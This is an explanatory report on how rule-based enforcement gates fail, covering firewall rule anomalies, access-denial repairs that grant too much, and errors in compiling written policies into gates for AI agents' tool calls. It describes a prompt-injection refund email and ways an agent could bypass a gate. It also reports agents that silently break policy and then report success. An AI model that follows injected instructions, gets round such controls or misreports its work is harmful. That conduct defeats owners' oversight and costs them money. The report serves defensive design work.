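# Why deterministic enforcement layers still fail, from specification errors to policy drift

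## What an enforcement layer does and the conditions its guarantee depends on

A deterministic enforcement layer is software that applies fixed rules to allow or block each requested action before it runs. Firewalls do this for network traffic, and access-control systems do it for files and databases. More recently, developers have begun to place such layers between AI agents and their tools. An AI agent is a language model that acts by writing tool calls, which are structured requests for single actions, such as sending an email or issuing a refund. Ordinary program code carries out each call. This report uses "gate" to mean any of these enforcement layers.

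A deterministic gate gives the same decision whenever the request, the rules and the recorded facts are the same. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, sells a gate for AI agents. One sample rule in its post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. The date is one of the facts, so the same refund request can pass one week and fail the next.

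A deterministic gate can still make wrong decisions. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, part of the manual for the same product, describes a refund tool with a limit of "$500 or less" but gives a rule that permits only amounts below 500. The gate will refuse every request for exactly $500, even though the owner's intent was to allow it. Intent here means what the owner wants allowed and forbidden, whether or not anyone has written it down. The policy is the full set of conditions on what may run, and a rule is one machine-checkable condition in it. Blocking an action that the intent permits is a false refusal, and allowing one that it forbids is a false admission, which is the error an attacker hopes for.

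### One request, step by step

All gates handle a request in much the same way. The gate intercepts the request and holds the action before it has any effect. It reads the request to identify the action and its values, then looks up facts that the request does not contain or that the requester should not be trusted to supply. Finally, it applies the rules and either releases the action or refuses it.

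Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe this path as an algorithm for their gate, FORGE, in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. When an agent attempts a tool call, FORGE finds the message that led to the call and waits until its record of the session has caught up with that message. It then gathers facts about the action, the user's identity, and earlier events that may have influenced the call. If the rules yield a denial, FORGE blocks the call and returns an explanation to the agent. If they yield a permission and no denial, the call goes ahead. If they yield neither, a default decision applies.

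The default for requests that no rule covers matters a lot, since no author of rules foresees every request. An allowlist specifies what is permitted and goes naturally with default deny, which means blocking whatever no rule permits. Anything the author failed to think of gets through a denylist, which specifies only what is forbidden.

### The refund gate

Consider an online shop whose support desk runs on an AI agent. The agent may refund up to $200 per order to the card that paid. Larger sums need a manager's approval. The shop places a gate in front of the refund tool, sets it to default deny and gives it two rules:

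1. Allow a refund if it goes to the card that paid for the order, and the refunds on that order, this one included, total no more than $200.
2. Allow a refund that takes the total above $200 if it goes to the card that paid, and the shop's approvals table holds a manager's approval for that order and amount.

The gate takes its facts (the paying card, the earlier refunds, the approvals) from the shop's own database and never from the model.

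Suppose a customer writes that an $85 kettle arrived broken. The agent calls the refund tool with the order number, the amount and a card ending in 4417. The gate holds the call, reads the three values and fetches the order. The order was paid for with that card, and the shop hasn't refunded any of it yet. The first rule matches, so the gate releases the call and the payment system refunds the $85.

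Another customer emails to request a $350 refund for a coffee machine. The email includes a false claim that a manager has already approved the refund and an instruction for support to process it at once. This is a prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads that the agent then follows as an instruction. The agent calls the refund tool for $350, to the right card. The amount is over $200, so the first rule does not match. The approvals table has no entry for the order, so the second does not match either. The gate blocks the call and returns the reason, and the agent can now ask a real manager. No software had to recognise the email as an attack, which Palumbo and colleagues consider a main advantage of their design. The design treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything.

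### The same path in other software

A firewall intercepts packets, the small units in which data crosses a network. Radack (2009), in *Protecting Information Systems with Firewalls*, sorts firewalls by how much of the traffic they can interpret. Packet filters, the older type, use addresses and similar header information, ignore the content, and cannot link packets from the same session. Stateful firewalls also keep a table of each open connection's addresses, port numbers and state, and block packets that do not fit the expected state. Some products check the rules in order until one matches. Radack advises blocking by default all traffic, inbound and outbound, that the policy does not expressly permit.

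An attack can also travel inside a connection that the firewall rightly allows, for instance in the text of a web form, so a web application firewall sits in front of the web server and reads the requests themselves. The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free collection of rules for such firewalls. Its *Anomaly Scoring* page explains that each matching rule adds points to a request's score, 5 for a critical match and fewer for milder ones, and that the firewall denies the request if the total reaches a threshold, by default 5. For example, one critical rule matches when the header that should give the request's length contains anything other than digits. The scheme is a weighted denylist, so a request that matches no rule scores zero and passes.

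*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, gives the classic picture of access control. Each protected object has a wall around it with one door, and a guard at the door demands a match between something the guard knows and something the visitor possesses. In the simplest version, the guard holds an access control list, which names those who may use the object. Newer systems often decide by attributes instead. A guide for US federal agencies by Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues defines this method as evaluating attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and sometimes the environment against a policy. A hospital could use it to let nurses open the records of patients on their own ward during their own shift.

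The gate for an AI agent's tool calls has the tidiest definition. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, write it as a function:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

Their function calls no language model and writes nothing to the database. The arguments need careful handling because the model wrote them. In one of AWS's sample rules, a bulk discount depends on the customer's tier and the order quantity. The model cannot alter the tier, which comes from the user's login token, but it supplies the quantity in its tool call. A value's recorded origin is called its provenance. In the refund gate, a card number from the payment record may look identical to one from a customer's email, and only their provenance distinguishes them.

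### Why developers put the check outside the model

The easier alternative is to write the $200 limit into the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model. Compliance then depends on the model applying every relevant rule before every action. When it fails to, often nothing stops the action, because many tools accept any well-formed call. Reddy and colleagues describe an airline tool that checks only that a reservation exists before cancelling it, even where the fare rules forbid cancellation. No error appears, and the agent reports success. When they tested a small model, gpt-4o-mini, on simulated airline customer service, 78% of the observed failures were silent in this way.

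A stronger model helps only partly. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, the same researchers' gates blocked at least one call in 43 of 250 trials. Some of those blocks may have been false refusals, since one of the four gates was right only 5% of the time when it fired on the small model's calls. AWS argues in its post that developers cannot trust the model's plan, so the model should not be responsible for enforcing limits on it. Checks inside each tool's code are more reliable, but they spread the policy across many programs, which makes it hard to audit.

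Enforcement layers have sharply reduced violations in tests. Palumbo and colleagues prompted a GPT-4.1-mini agent not to leak confidential data, and it sent top-secret files to an attacker in all five trials. With FORGE in place, it sent them in none. Five trials of one scenario on a small model are thin evidence, but *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) found an effect in the same direction on a larger scale. When a gate was added to an agent that had the policy only in its prompt, the share of data-changing calls that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in an airline setting and from 30.8% to 6.9% in a retail one. The remaining violations are a reason to examine what a gate guarantees.

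### The reference monitor

The standard answer dates from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, took as the threat a malicious user who has legitimate access and can run programs of their own. The proposed defence was the reference monitor: a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs with a list of authorised kinds of access. Anderson set three requirements for it:

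- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The last condition is mainly about whether people can know that the mechanism is correct. A very large mechanism might decide every case correctly, but nobody could certify that it does.

Anderson applied the requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. A hardware register confined each program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for complete analysis, and several teams had already broken into it.

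Saltzer and Schroeder turned experience of this sort into eight design principles, two of which matter most for gates. The first, complete mediation, requires every action with an effect to pass through the gate, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They are also wary of any system that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. The second, fail-safe defaults, means basing decisions on permission rather than exclusion, as default deny does. They favor this because people notice a mistake sooner when it blocks a permitted action than when it allows a forbidden one. If a typing error stops the refund gate's first rule from ever matching, legitimate refunds fail and customers complain the same day. If the shop had instead written a rule forbidding large refunds and made the same error there, it would pay out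 refunds it meant to block, and no customer would complain.

The asymmetry has a limit, because a permission that is too broad is as hard to notice as a missing prohibition. AWS gives the example of a rule that allows a discount when the quantity is at least 100 or below 100, which means it always allows the discount.

Builders of tool-call gates now claim that their designs meet Anderson's requirements. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a gate that is the only connection between an agent and its tools, runs in a separate process from the model, and has four layers that a developer can test separately. The claim that the gate is always invoked depends on the paper's assumption that the agent has no other path to the tools.

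### The guarantee as a conditional

Anderson's requirements concern the mechanism. The list of authorised accesses comes from outside, and the concept is silent on whether that list is right. A guarantee about what the owner actually wants needs more conditions, and it takes this form. No action that the intent forbids will run, provided that:

1. the rules match the intent;
2. the gate reads the request and the facts correctly;
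3. every effect passes through the gate;
4. the policy is one the gate can decide;
5. the rules still fit the world;
6. the gate is running and blocking;
7. nobody unauthorised can change the gate, its rules or its facts.

If any condition fails, the guarantee no longer rules out harm, though harm may not follow. The guarantee also covers only false admissions, so a gate that blocked everything would meet it but be useless.

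A specification error is a difference between rules and intent that is present when someone writes the rules. The refund gate has one, because nothing in its two rules stops the agent from refunding $150 on a $30 order. The shop surely never wanted that, but no one wrote a rule against it. *Agenra* (2026) notes of its own gate for agents that a monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from its policy. Policy drift is a difference that grows after deployment because the system, its users or the rules change. If the shop opens a British branch and the amount field starts to hold pounds, a limit of 200 admits refunds worth more than $200, even though nobody has changed the rule.

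A request with three labelled fields is easy for a gate to read correctly. *Tether* (2026) points out that existing gates for agents assume calls of that kind, with known meanings and explicit targets, and that agents working through a command line do not produce them. Even when a gate reads the request correctly, it may decide wrongly because its facts are out of date. If the refund history is a minute old, the gate may approve a second $200 refund on the same order. The gate also cannot stop an action it never receives. An agent that also has a password to the payment database can send money without calling the refund tool.

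A gate cannot decide some policies. The shop might want to refund only customers who are telling the truth, but no table records whether they are. Other policies depend on what happened earlier, and gates can account for some of that history. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that require an approval before a transfer or keep a running total within a session. *Kairos* (2026) argues that where provenance is only approximate and nobody can specify the intent in advance, a gate that can only allow or refuse must err towards refusing legitimate work or towards allowing attacks.

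When a gate cannot decide, for instance because its own code has crashed, it must either block the action (fail closed) or let it through (fail open). Reddy and colleagues chose to fail open so that bugs in their gates would not cause new false refusals. That is reasonable on a benchmark, but in the refund gate it would let anyone able to crash the check collect the money.

Finally, the guarantee depends on the agent being unable to alter the enforcement layer. *Agenra* lets the agent call tools but not change the policy or issue approvals. In the shop, the approvals table needs the same protection, since an agent that could write to it could approve its own refunds. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the gate's decisions to hold. For FORGE, this includes the code that intercepts calls, the code that tracks provenance and the monitor that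 evaluates the rules. Developers can reduce how much they must trust without proof by using formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program or policy has a stated property, but the proof holds only under its stated assumptions.

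## Mistakes in firewall and access rules written by people

The guarantee depends first on rules that match the intent. People have a long record of getting firewall rules wrong, and some of their mistakes can't be found by checking each rule on its own, because they come from the order of the rules.

### A prohibition that never applies

Many firewalls read their rules in order from the top. Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005) describe the procedure in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*. The firewall compares a packet's header with the first rule. If every field matches (the protocol, the two addresses, and the port numbers, which identify the service), the firewall applies that rule's action and stops. Otherwise it tries the next rule. A packet that matches no rule gets the default action, which Al-Shaer and colleagues assume is to deny.

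Suppose the online shop with the refund gate also has a firewall in front of its servers. Its administrator writes four rules and sets the default to deny:

| Rule | From | To | Service | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | anywhere | web server | web | allow |
| 2 | office network | any server | any | allow |
| 3 | warehouse terminals | payment database | any | deny |
| 4 | web server | payment database | database | allow |

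The warehouse terminals belong to the office network, and the payment database is one of the servers. Rule 3 exists because the owner wants warehouse staff to reach the stock system but never the payment data.

Suppose a warehouse terminal sends a packet to the payment database. Rule 1 does not match, because the packet is not going to the web server. Rule 2 matches, because the packet comes from the office network and is going to a server. The firewall lets it through without checking rule 3. Rule 3 never takes effect, because any packet that fits it has already matched rule 2. Default deny does not block the packet either, because it applies only to packets that match no rule.

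Swapping rules 2 and 3 fixes the problem. The firewall then blocks the terminals from the database but still lets them reach the stock system. In a gate like FORGE, where a denial overrides any permission, the order would not have mattered. But that design makes exceptions harder to write. If the shop's administrator denied the terminals access to all servers and then added a permission for the stock system, the denial would override that permission and the warehouse could not work.

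### The catalogue of anomalies

Al-Shaer and colleagues classify the ways in which two rules can interfere. Let M(R) be the set of packets that match rule R, and let rule A stand above rule B. In terms of sets, their main definitions come to this:

- **Shadowing:** A and B have different actions, and M(A) contains all of M(B). B never takes effect.
- **Generalisation:** A and B have different actions, and M(B) contains all of M(A) and more. A is an exception to B.
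- **Correlation:** A and B have different actions, and M(A) and M(B) overlap, but neither contains the other. The order decides what happens to the packets in the overlap.
- **Redundancy:** A and B have the same action, one set contains the other, and removing one of the rules would change no decision.

In the shop's original list, rule 2 shadows rule 3. After the swap, the broad permission is a generalisation of the prohibition above it. This is the normal way to write an exception, so Al-Shaer and colleagues treat generalisation only as a warning. Correlation would occur if the shop added a rule denying Telnet, an old unencrypted service for remote login, from anywhere to any server. A Telnet packet from the office would match both this rule and rule 2, and the higher rule in the list would apply. A rule allowing the office to reach the web server by web would be redundant, because rule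 1 already allows everyone to. It would admit no new traffic, but it could mislead an administrator, who might delete rule 1 to take the website offline and find that the office could still open it.

Shadowing is the most serious of the four anomalies. It can cause false admissions if the shadowed rule is a prohibition, or false refusals if it is a permission. Software can search a rule list for all four, though comparing rules two at a time misses a rule that two earlier rules cover together but neither covers alone. A list that passes the search may still not do what the administrator intended. If the shop's administrator deleted rule 3, the anomaly would disappear, but the warehouse terminals would still reach the payment data.

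Al-Shaer and colleagues tested how often competent people make these mistakes by giving 12 network administrators written security requirements and asking them to write the rules. One exercise involved a single firewall and took about 40 rules on average. The other involved three firewalls and took about 90. Anomalies amounted to about 8% of the experts' rules for the single firewall and 18% for the three, compared with 27% and 39% for beginners. The exact percentages mean little because there were only 12 people spread over three levels of experience. Many of the anomalies were also redundant rules, which change no decision. Still, even the experts made mistakes on a short exercise with written requirements.

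### Two surveys of working firewalls

In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004), Avishai Wool, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, looked for 12 types of error in 37 firewall rule sets that companies were using. The rule sets were collected in 2000 and 2001, and all were for one product, Check Point's FireWall-1. Nine of the 12 errors appeared in more than half of the rule sets. Almost 80% of the firewalls had a rule that let any service in from outside. One firewall had a single error, and the rest had more.

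Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the study on 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco's PIX. This time Wool checked for 36 types of error, all of which could occur on either make. Forty-two percent of the firewalls let in Microsoft's file and printer sharing services from outside, a route that many internet worms had used. More than 60% had a rule that allowed some source to reach any destination with any service. The most common error, found in over 80%, was to let more than 256 addresses send email directly to the internet, when normally only mail servers should.

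Wool also measured how complicated each rule set was. For a Check Point firewall the formula is:

FC = (rules × interfaces) + objects

An interface is one of the firewall's network connections, and the objects are the named machines and groups of addresses that the rules refer to. The formula multiplies rules by interfaces because a Check Point rule applies at every interface, while a Cisco PIX has a separate list for each. For a Cisco firewall, FC is simply the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50, to discount the standard lines that every file contains. Wool then fitted a line to the 84 results:

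errors ≈ 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10

A Check Point firewall with the median number of rules (79), interfaces (4) and objects (572) has a complexity of 79 × 4 + 572 = 888. The base-10 logarithm of 888 is about 2.95, so the formula predicts 8 × 2.95 − 10, or between 13 and 14 errors out of a possible 36. It predicts eight more errors for a rule set ten times as complex. The formula fits Cisco files less well. It predicts 10 errors for the median file of 365 lines, but the median number found was 6.

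Wool concludes that small rule sets are safer and advises companies to give a new part of the network its own firewall instead of adding it to the main one. Larger rule sets did have more errors, but this correlation supports the advice less well than it seems to. Wool counted each type of error once per firewall, however many rules contained it, and a firewall with 600 rules has more chances to contain each type than a firewall with ten. Splitting a rule set also doesn't reduce the predicted total. By the formula, one firewall of complexity 1,000 has 14 errors, while two of complexity 500 have between 11 and 12 each, or about 23 together. Separate firewalls do limit what any one error exposes, which may well be worth the extra errors. But someone then has to keep the firewalls consistent with one another, and in the exercise by Al-Shaer and colleagues the anomaly rate was higher across three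 firewalls than on one.

Newer software made no difference in the later survey, though it had seemed to help in the 2004 one, where the average number of errors fell from 9.6 to 7.2 with Check Point's version 4.1. Wool's explanation is that eight of the 12 original error types depended on general settings, and version 4.1 shipped with safer defaults for them. All 36 types in the later survey come from rules that administrators write themselves. A vendor can correct a bad default for every new customer, but it cannot know which machines a particular customer wants to expose.

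These surveys cannot give an error rate for firewalls in general. The rule sets came from organisations willing to pay for an audit or for auditing software, some perhaps because their rules were already hard to manage. Wool co-founded AlgoSec, which sells the software, and so had a commercial interest in the conclusion. Wool's *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (2009), a longer account of the second survey, acknowledges that the sample may over-represent complex, badly configured firewalls.

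A deeper problem is that Wool judged every rule set by general security guidelines, without knowing what the owners wanted. This method can count as an error something the owner intended. Wool concedes, for example, that sending email directly may be appropriate in a small company. The method can also miss real specification errors. Web access from outside counts as an error only if it reaches more than 256 addresses, on the reasoning that hardly any network has that many web servers, so a rule that exposes a single machine by mistake, such as the payroll server, passes. Wool calls the findings a rough baseline and suspects that the actual protection was worse.

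The data are also about twenty years old. A more recent indication for web applications is the OWASP Top 10:2025, a ranking of security risks by the organisation behind the Core Rule Set. Broken access control is first and security misconfiguration is second, up from fifth in 2021. Broken access control includes programs that never check permissions, so the ranking doesn't show how much of the risk comes from badly written rules.

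### How a complaint turns into a loose rule

Some rules become too loose when an administrator, often in a hurry, fixes a complaint from someone who was wrongly denied access. Xu and colleagues (2017), in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, studied these fixes using cases from the forums and mailing lists where administrators ask one another for help. Many of the bad fixes came from administrators who did not know why the software had denied a request and loosened one setting after another until it was allowed. Xu and colleagues put much of the blame on the software, which often gives too little information about why it denied access.

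The study found that 38.1% of the problems ended with a repair that granted too much access. The cases are real, but the figure probably overstates the rate for all repairs, since people who fix a problem quickly have no reason to post about it. Shen, Shan and Zhou took the figure as a starting point in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*. They describe a case in which a user could not download a file and the server reported only that permission was denied. The administrator tried several blind fixes, some of which opened the server to more users. The cause was a setting that listed forbidden file names.

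Programs often log too little when they refuse access. Shen and colleagues examined the code of five widely used server programs and found that, with normal settings, 14% to 65% of the places where a program refuses access write nothing to the log. They then built a tool to help developers record who was refused, what action they attempted and on what object.

To test improved log messages, researchers gave 32 administrators six real problems on two server programs. Half saw the original messages and half saw the improved ones. With the original messages, the administrators produced 27 insecure repairs in 96 attempts. With the improved messages, they produced one. In one of the problems, a database user needed a single uncommon privilege to link a new table to an existing one. The original message did not name the privilege, and 8 of the 16 administrators who saw it granted every privilege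 on the table, including permission to delete its contents. Administrators at work may do worse, because the participants had a guide to the software, half an hour for each problem and no users pressing them for a fix.

Even a perfect message leaves the administrator with a choice, because several fixes may resolve the same complaint. In *Multiview*, Shen, Shan and Zhou give the example of a student volunteer who has to read this year's applications to a university, which are in a folder that only staff can open. The administrator could write a rule for that one folder, open the folder that holds every year's applications, or add the student to the staff group. Any of these would satisfy the student. Only the first matches the intent, but the other two take less work, or at least less thought.

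*Multiview* is a tool that works out the possible repairs and lists what other access each would allow. In a test with 11 professionals and 9 graduate students, it cut the share of insecure repairs from 44% to 2%. The two tools' builders ran both tests, and an administrator using either tool still needs to know what the owner wants. In the logging test, one administrator granted too much access even with the better message on the screen.

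Nobody is likely to correct a fix that grants too much access. Shen and colleagues point out that users report being denied access but rarely notice, let alone complain, when they have more than they need. The excess may go unnoticed until after an attacker has used it.

### Small rule sets and default deny

The usual remedy is to keep the rule set small and block whatever it does not permit. Saltzer and Schroeder correctly argued for this default deny approach on the grounds that people notice a wrongful refusal sooner than a wrongful admission. Bauer, Garriss and Reiter (2011), in *Detecting and resolving policy misconfigurations in access-control systems*, remark that everyone has met a wrongful refusal at some point, and that the usual cause is a misconfigured rule. But the access-denied studies suggest that people fix many wrongful refusals in ways that create wrongful admissions.

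For example, both of the refund gate's rules require the money to go to the card that paid. Suppose a customer returns a $60 toaster after the bank has replaced their card with one that has a new number. The agent calls the refund tool with the new number, neither rule matches, and the gate blocks a refund the owner would gladly pay. After a dozen complaints about blocked refunds, someone deletes the card condition from the first rule. The complaints stop, but an email that tricks the agent into refunding $150 on another customer's order to the attacker's card will now succeed too, because the gate no longer checks where refunds under $200 go.

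A safe repair would keep the first rule unchanged and add a third that allows refunds of up to $200 to a card that the payment company's records list as the replacement for the card used to pay. This makes the policy longer, so a manager who judged the policy by its size would have preferred the dangerous repair, which made it shorter.

A firewall policy can be simple and still be unsafe, as with a single rule that allows everything to everyone. In Wool's 2004 survey, the only reasonably well-configured firewalls were very simple, but two of the simplest had at least six of the 12 errors surveyed. It seems better to limit how many kinds of decision one firewall handles, and then write as many narrow rules as those decisions need.

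These problems are not a reason to prefer a denylist, because default deny refuses unforeseen cases, which gives somebody the chance to write the right rule. Even in the forum cases, more than half of the repairs did not grant too much access.

How much of that advantage remains depends on how the owner handles refusals. The log should record which condition failed and on what values, so that the person making the repair can see that the card number, not the amount, caused the refusal. When nobody has time to work out the right rule, handling the one case separately is safer than loosening the policy. In the shop, a manager can refund the $60 by hand and leave the gate's rules as they are until someone has written the third rule.

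## Errors in turning a written policy into rules for an AI agent

Firewall administrators write rules directly, but the policy for an AI agent usually starts as prose, in the kind of document a company gives new staff, and someone has to translate it into rules that a gate can check. Developers now often use a language model for this, and the gate then enforces any mistakes the model makes. In one case, a retailer's policy said to authenticate customers before doing anything else, and the model turned this into a rule that forbade authenticating them.

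The example comes from NOMOS, a compiler that Yu and colleagues built to turn written policies into gates. They counted the defects in the model's rules before repairing them, so their work is the best record of errors at this step.

### From a sentence to a rule

NOMOS splits the policy document into clauses. A language model with 26 billion parameters then proposes candidate rules for each clause. Ordinary code checks the candidates, repairs or rejects the defective ones, and writes out those that remain. Because the model's output varies from run to run, NOMOS runs the extraction five times and keeps only what appears in a majority of the runs.

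A rule has five parts:

r = (id, type, tools, predicate, clause)

Each rule in NOMOS has an id, which is a label, and a clause, which is the policy sentence, kept so that people can audit the rule. The rule also names the tools it guards and has a predicate, which is a yes-or-no condition from a fixed list, each with its own code to evaluate it. People prepare the list for each kind of business, and the model matches clauses with conditions and tools. For example, the airline sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that guards the tool for updating a reservation's flights, with the predicate "cabin is basic economy".

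A rule's type is either a prohibition, which blocks the call while the predicate holds, or a precondition, which blocks the call until it holds. The two differ most when a fact is missing. Suppose the shop with the refund gate wants a manager to decide on refunds over $200. As a precondition, the rule blocks a large refund until the approvals table shows that a manager has approved it. As a prohibition, it might block a large refund while the table shows that a manager has refused it. The two rules agree once a manager has decided. But if no manager has decided yet, the table has no entry, so the precondition blocks the refund and the prohibition lets it through.

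For this reason NOMOS prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation. Palumbo and colleagues dealt with the same problem in a policy for FORGE. One of their prohibitions blocks certain outgoing actions if the destination does not come from a trusted source. An action with an empty destination field would have passed because there was no destination to check. They added a second rule to block such actions.

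### Rules that cannot work

Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on two policies from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a company's written policy. The model proposed 79 candidate rules for the airline policy and 53 for the retail policy. Many had structural defects, meaning they named real tools but could not work as written.

| Defect | Airline | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
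| Blocks the tool needed to satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| Sets a condition that nothing can meet | 5 | 0 |
| Has no definite scope | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

The authentication rule is an example of the first defect. The retailer's policy requires the agent to identify the customer by email, or by name and postcode, at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that look customers up, until the agent had identified the customer. No conversation could have got past that step. NOMOS repaired the rule by exempting those two tools.

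The airline's policy requires the customer's confirmation before any change to the booking database. Some candidate rules extended this requirement to eight tools that only look up information or do calculations, so a customer would have had to approve a flight status check. NOMOS narrowed these rules to tools that change data.

A rule can also depend on information that a tool never receives. The retailer's policy requires the agent to collect all the items to be changed into a list before calling the tool. The model applied this requirement to the tools for changing an order's address and payment method, which take no list of items. A gate that requires the missing list may block the tool permanently. A prohibition that depends on a missing argument may never take effect, and in a separate test with prompt injections, prohibitions with this defect let attacks through.

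Other candidate rules required authentication at the airline, where no tool can authenticate anyone. The largest group of defects was rules meant to cover "every tool", which NOMOS could not narrow to particular tools and rejected.

NOMOS finds such defects with a simple comparison of names. Two tables list which tools can satisfy each condition and which arguments the condition reads, and NOMOS checks these names against the tools' published descriptions. Unlike systems such as VeriGuard, it doesn't need a theorem prover.

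The totals are not error rates per policy sentence, because the candidates came from five runs over the same text and one misreading could count several times. After merging duplicates, NOMOS kept 10 rules for the airline and 5 for the retailer. A second test gives a better indication of the damage. When Yu and colleagues switched off the checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function.

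A stronger, frontier model made the same kinds of mistakes when it translated the airline policy. Six of its 91 candidate rules referred to an argument that the tool did not have. One rule that passed the first round of checks required authentication for all 14 airline tools, and would have refused every call if NOMOS had not checked the rules again when loading them.

Most of these defects would be obvious in use, since users would quickly complain about a gate that refuses everything. The gaps left by removing them are less visible. When NOMOS rejects a candidate rule, the policy sentence behind it has no rule unless another candidate covers it. The checks also examine rules mostly one at a time, so two rules can each pass and still deadlock if each blocks the tool needed to satisfy the other.

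### The telecom rule that became its opposite

A rule can run without errors and still misstate the policy. While developing NOMOS, Yu and colleagues compiled a telecom company's policy into rules. The policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending the customer a payment request. The correct rule is a precondition that blocks the request until the records show an overdue bill. The compiler instead produced a prohibition that blocked the request while a bill was overdue.

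The two rules disagree in every case:

| Is a bill overdue? | What the policy wants | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | allow the request | block it |
| No | block the request | allow it |

The rule passed the structural checks because its condition was on the list, the tool existed, and nothing prevented the rule from taking effect. The same prohibition also applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it made sense because a customer should pay an overdue bill before getting the line back.

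Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded conversations in which the agent had worked without a gate. They selected the runs that the benchmark had scored as successful. For each tool call in those runs, they worked out the facts known at that moment and what the gate would have decided. The replay needs no further model calls, and because the gate is deterministic, it gives exactly the decision the gate would have returned at that point in the recording.

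In the successful runs, the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests (95.9%) and none of the 44 calls to restore a line. NOMOS flags any pairing of a rule and a tool with a refusal rate of at least 90%, so it flagged the rule's pairing with payment requests and kept its pairing with line restoration. About half of the successful telecom runs included a payment request, so the error would have disrupted much of the agent's work.

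NOMOS can repair such an error by detaching the rule from the flagged tool. This stops the false refusals, but until someone writes the precondition, the original instruction is unenforced and the agent could request payment of bills that are not due.

Replay has other limits. A gate may be right to refuse a call from a successful run, because the benchmark mainly checks the final result and the run may still contain violations. At the retailer, 52 of the 239 successful runs without a gate included at least one violation by the strictest reading of the policy. The recording also continues as if the refusal had never happened, whereas a live agent might ask the customer for confirmation and try again.

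A high refusal rate is hard to interpret. The airline's confirmation rule would have refused five of the six bookings in successful runs, close to the 90% threshold, yet it was mostly enforcing a strict reading of a real requirement. Because replay counts refusals, it can't detect a missing rule or one that is too weak. It also can't test a rule on a tool the agent never used, and no successful airline run included a call to the tool that issues compensation certificates.

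### One sentence, two readings

The basic economy rule is too broad, even though it looks like a faithful translation. The tool for updating a reservation's flights also changes the cabin, and another part of the airline's policy lets basic economy passengers upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights. In a sample of refusals from successful runs, the rule had blocked 15 cabin changes. At least four were false refusals. The other 11 had possible faults that the gate did not check for, such as how the agent presented the price.

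Yu and colleagues checked the compiled airline rules against a second set written by hand. The handwritten rules contained the same error, blocking every flight update on a basic economy booking, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. The FORGE version of the airline policy avoids the error by blocking the update only when the flights themselves change.

The confirmation clause is harder to turn into a rule because it is ambiguous. It requires the agent to list the details of an action and obtain an explicit "yes" before changing the database. If a customer agrees to a plan with three changes, NOMOS applies the "yes" only to the first change and requires a new one for the second. FORGE's airline policy accepts a confirmation anywhere in the earlier messages that led to the action, even if it concerned a different reservation. NOMOS's reading annoys customers who have already agreed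 to everything, while FORGE's could let a "yes" to a seat change authorise a cancellation.

The choice of reading greatly changes how often the agent appears to break the policy. Under the strict reading, 66.3% of the ungated airline agent's data-changing calls broke it. If one "yes" covers all the changes the agent has announced, 36.8% did. Neither reading is a programming error, and only the airline can say which one it meant.

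The hand-written rules used for checking also omit half of the sentence. They check that the customer agreed but not that the agent listed the details first, because Yu and colleagues considered that impossible to check by machine. A translator who leaves out such a requirement should tell the owner, who may otherwise assume that the gate covers the whole sentence.

### Violations before and after gating

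Despite these errors, the compiled gates prevented most violations. The share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116) for the airline and from 30.8% (188 of 611) to 6.9% (40 of 582) for the retailer. Yu and colleagues counted violations with their hand-written rules, since a gate judged by its own rules would look almost perfect. Under the looser reading of the confirmation clause, the share fell from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for the retailer.

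The gate also refused 226 attempts by the airline agent, and the number of changes that went through fell by two thirds. This doesn't seem to have hurt the customers, since the share of tasks completed rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. That difference could be chance for single attempts, but it was clearer when the agent had to succeed two, three or four times in a row. At the retailer, the number of changes barely moved, and task success fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which is well within chance.

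Most of the retailer's 40 remaining violations came from errors in translating the policy into rules. Of these 40, 21 broke one of two clauses that the compiler had produced no rule for. One clause covers where refunds may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself. Another 14 broke the confirmation clause, mostly because the compiled rule did not cover the tool for changing a customer's address.

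The two missing clauses also reveal a weakness in the measurement, because the checker's hand-written rules did not originally cover these cases either. Yu and colleagues discovered the gap when they had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, review a sample of 160 calls and then examined its disagreements with the checker. Adding two rules to the checker raised the retailer's measured violation rate with the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the gate had not changed. But in 30 of its 77 disagreements with the checker over clauses the checker covered, the reviewing model was wrong about facts that the transcripts settled.

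### How often a refusal is right

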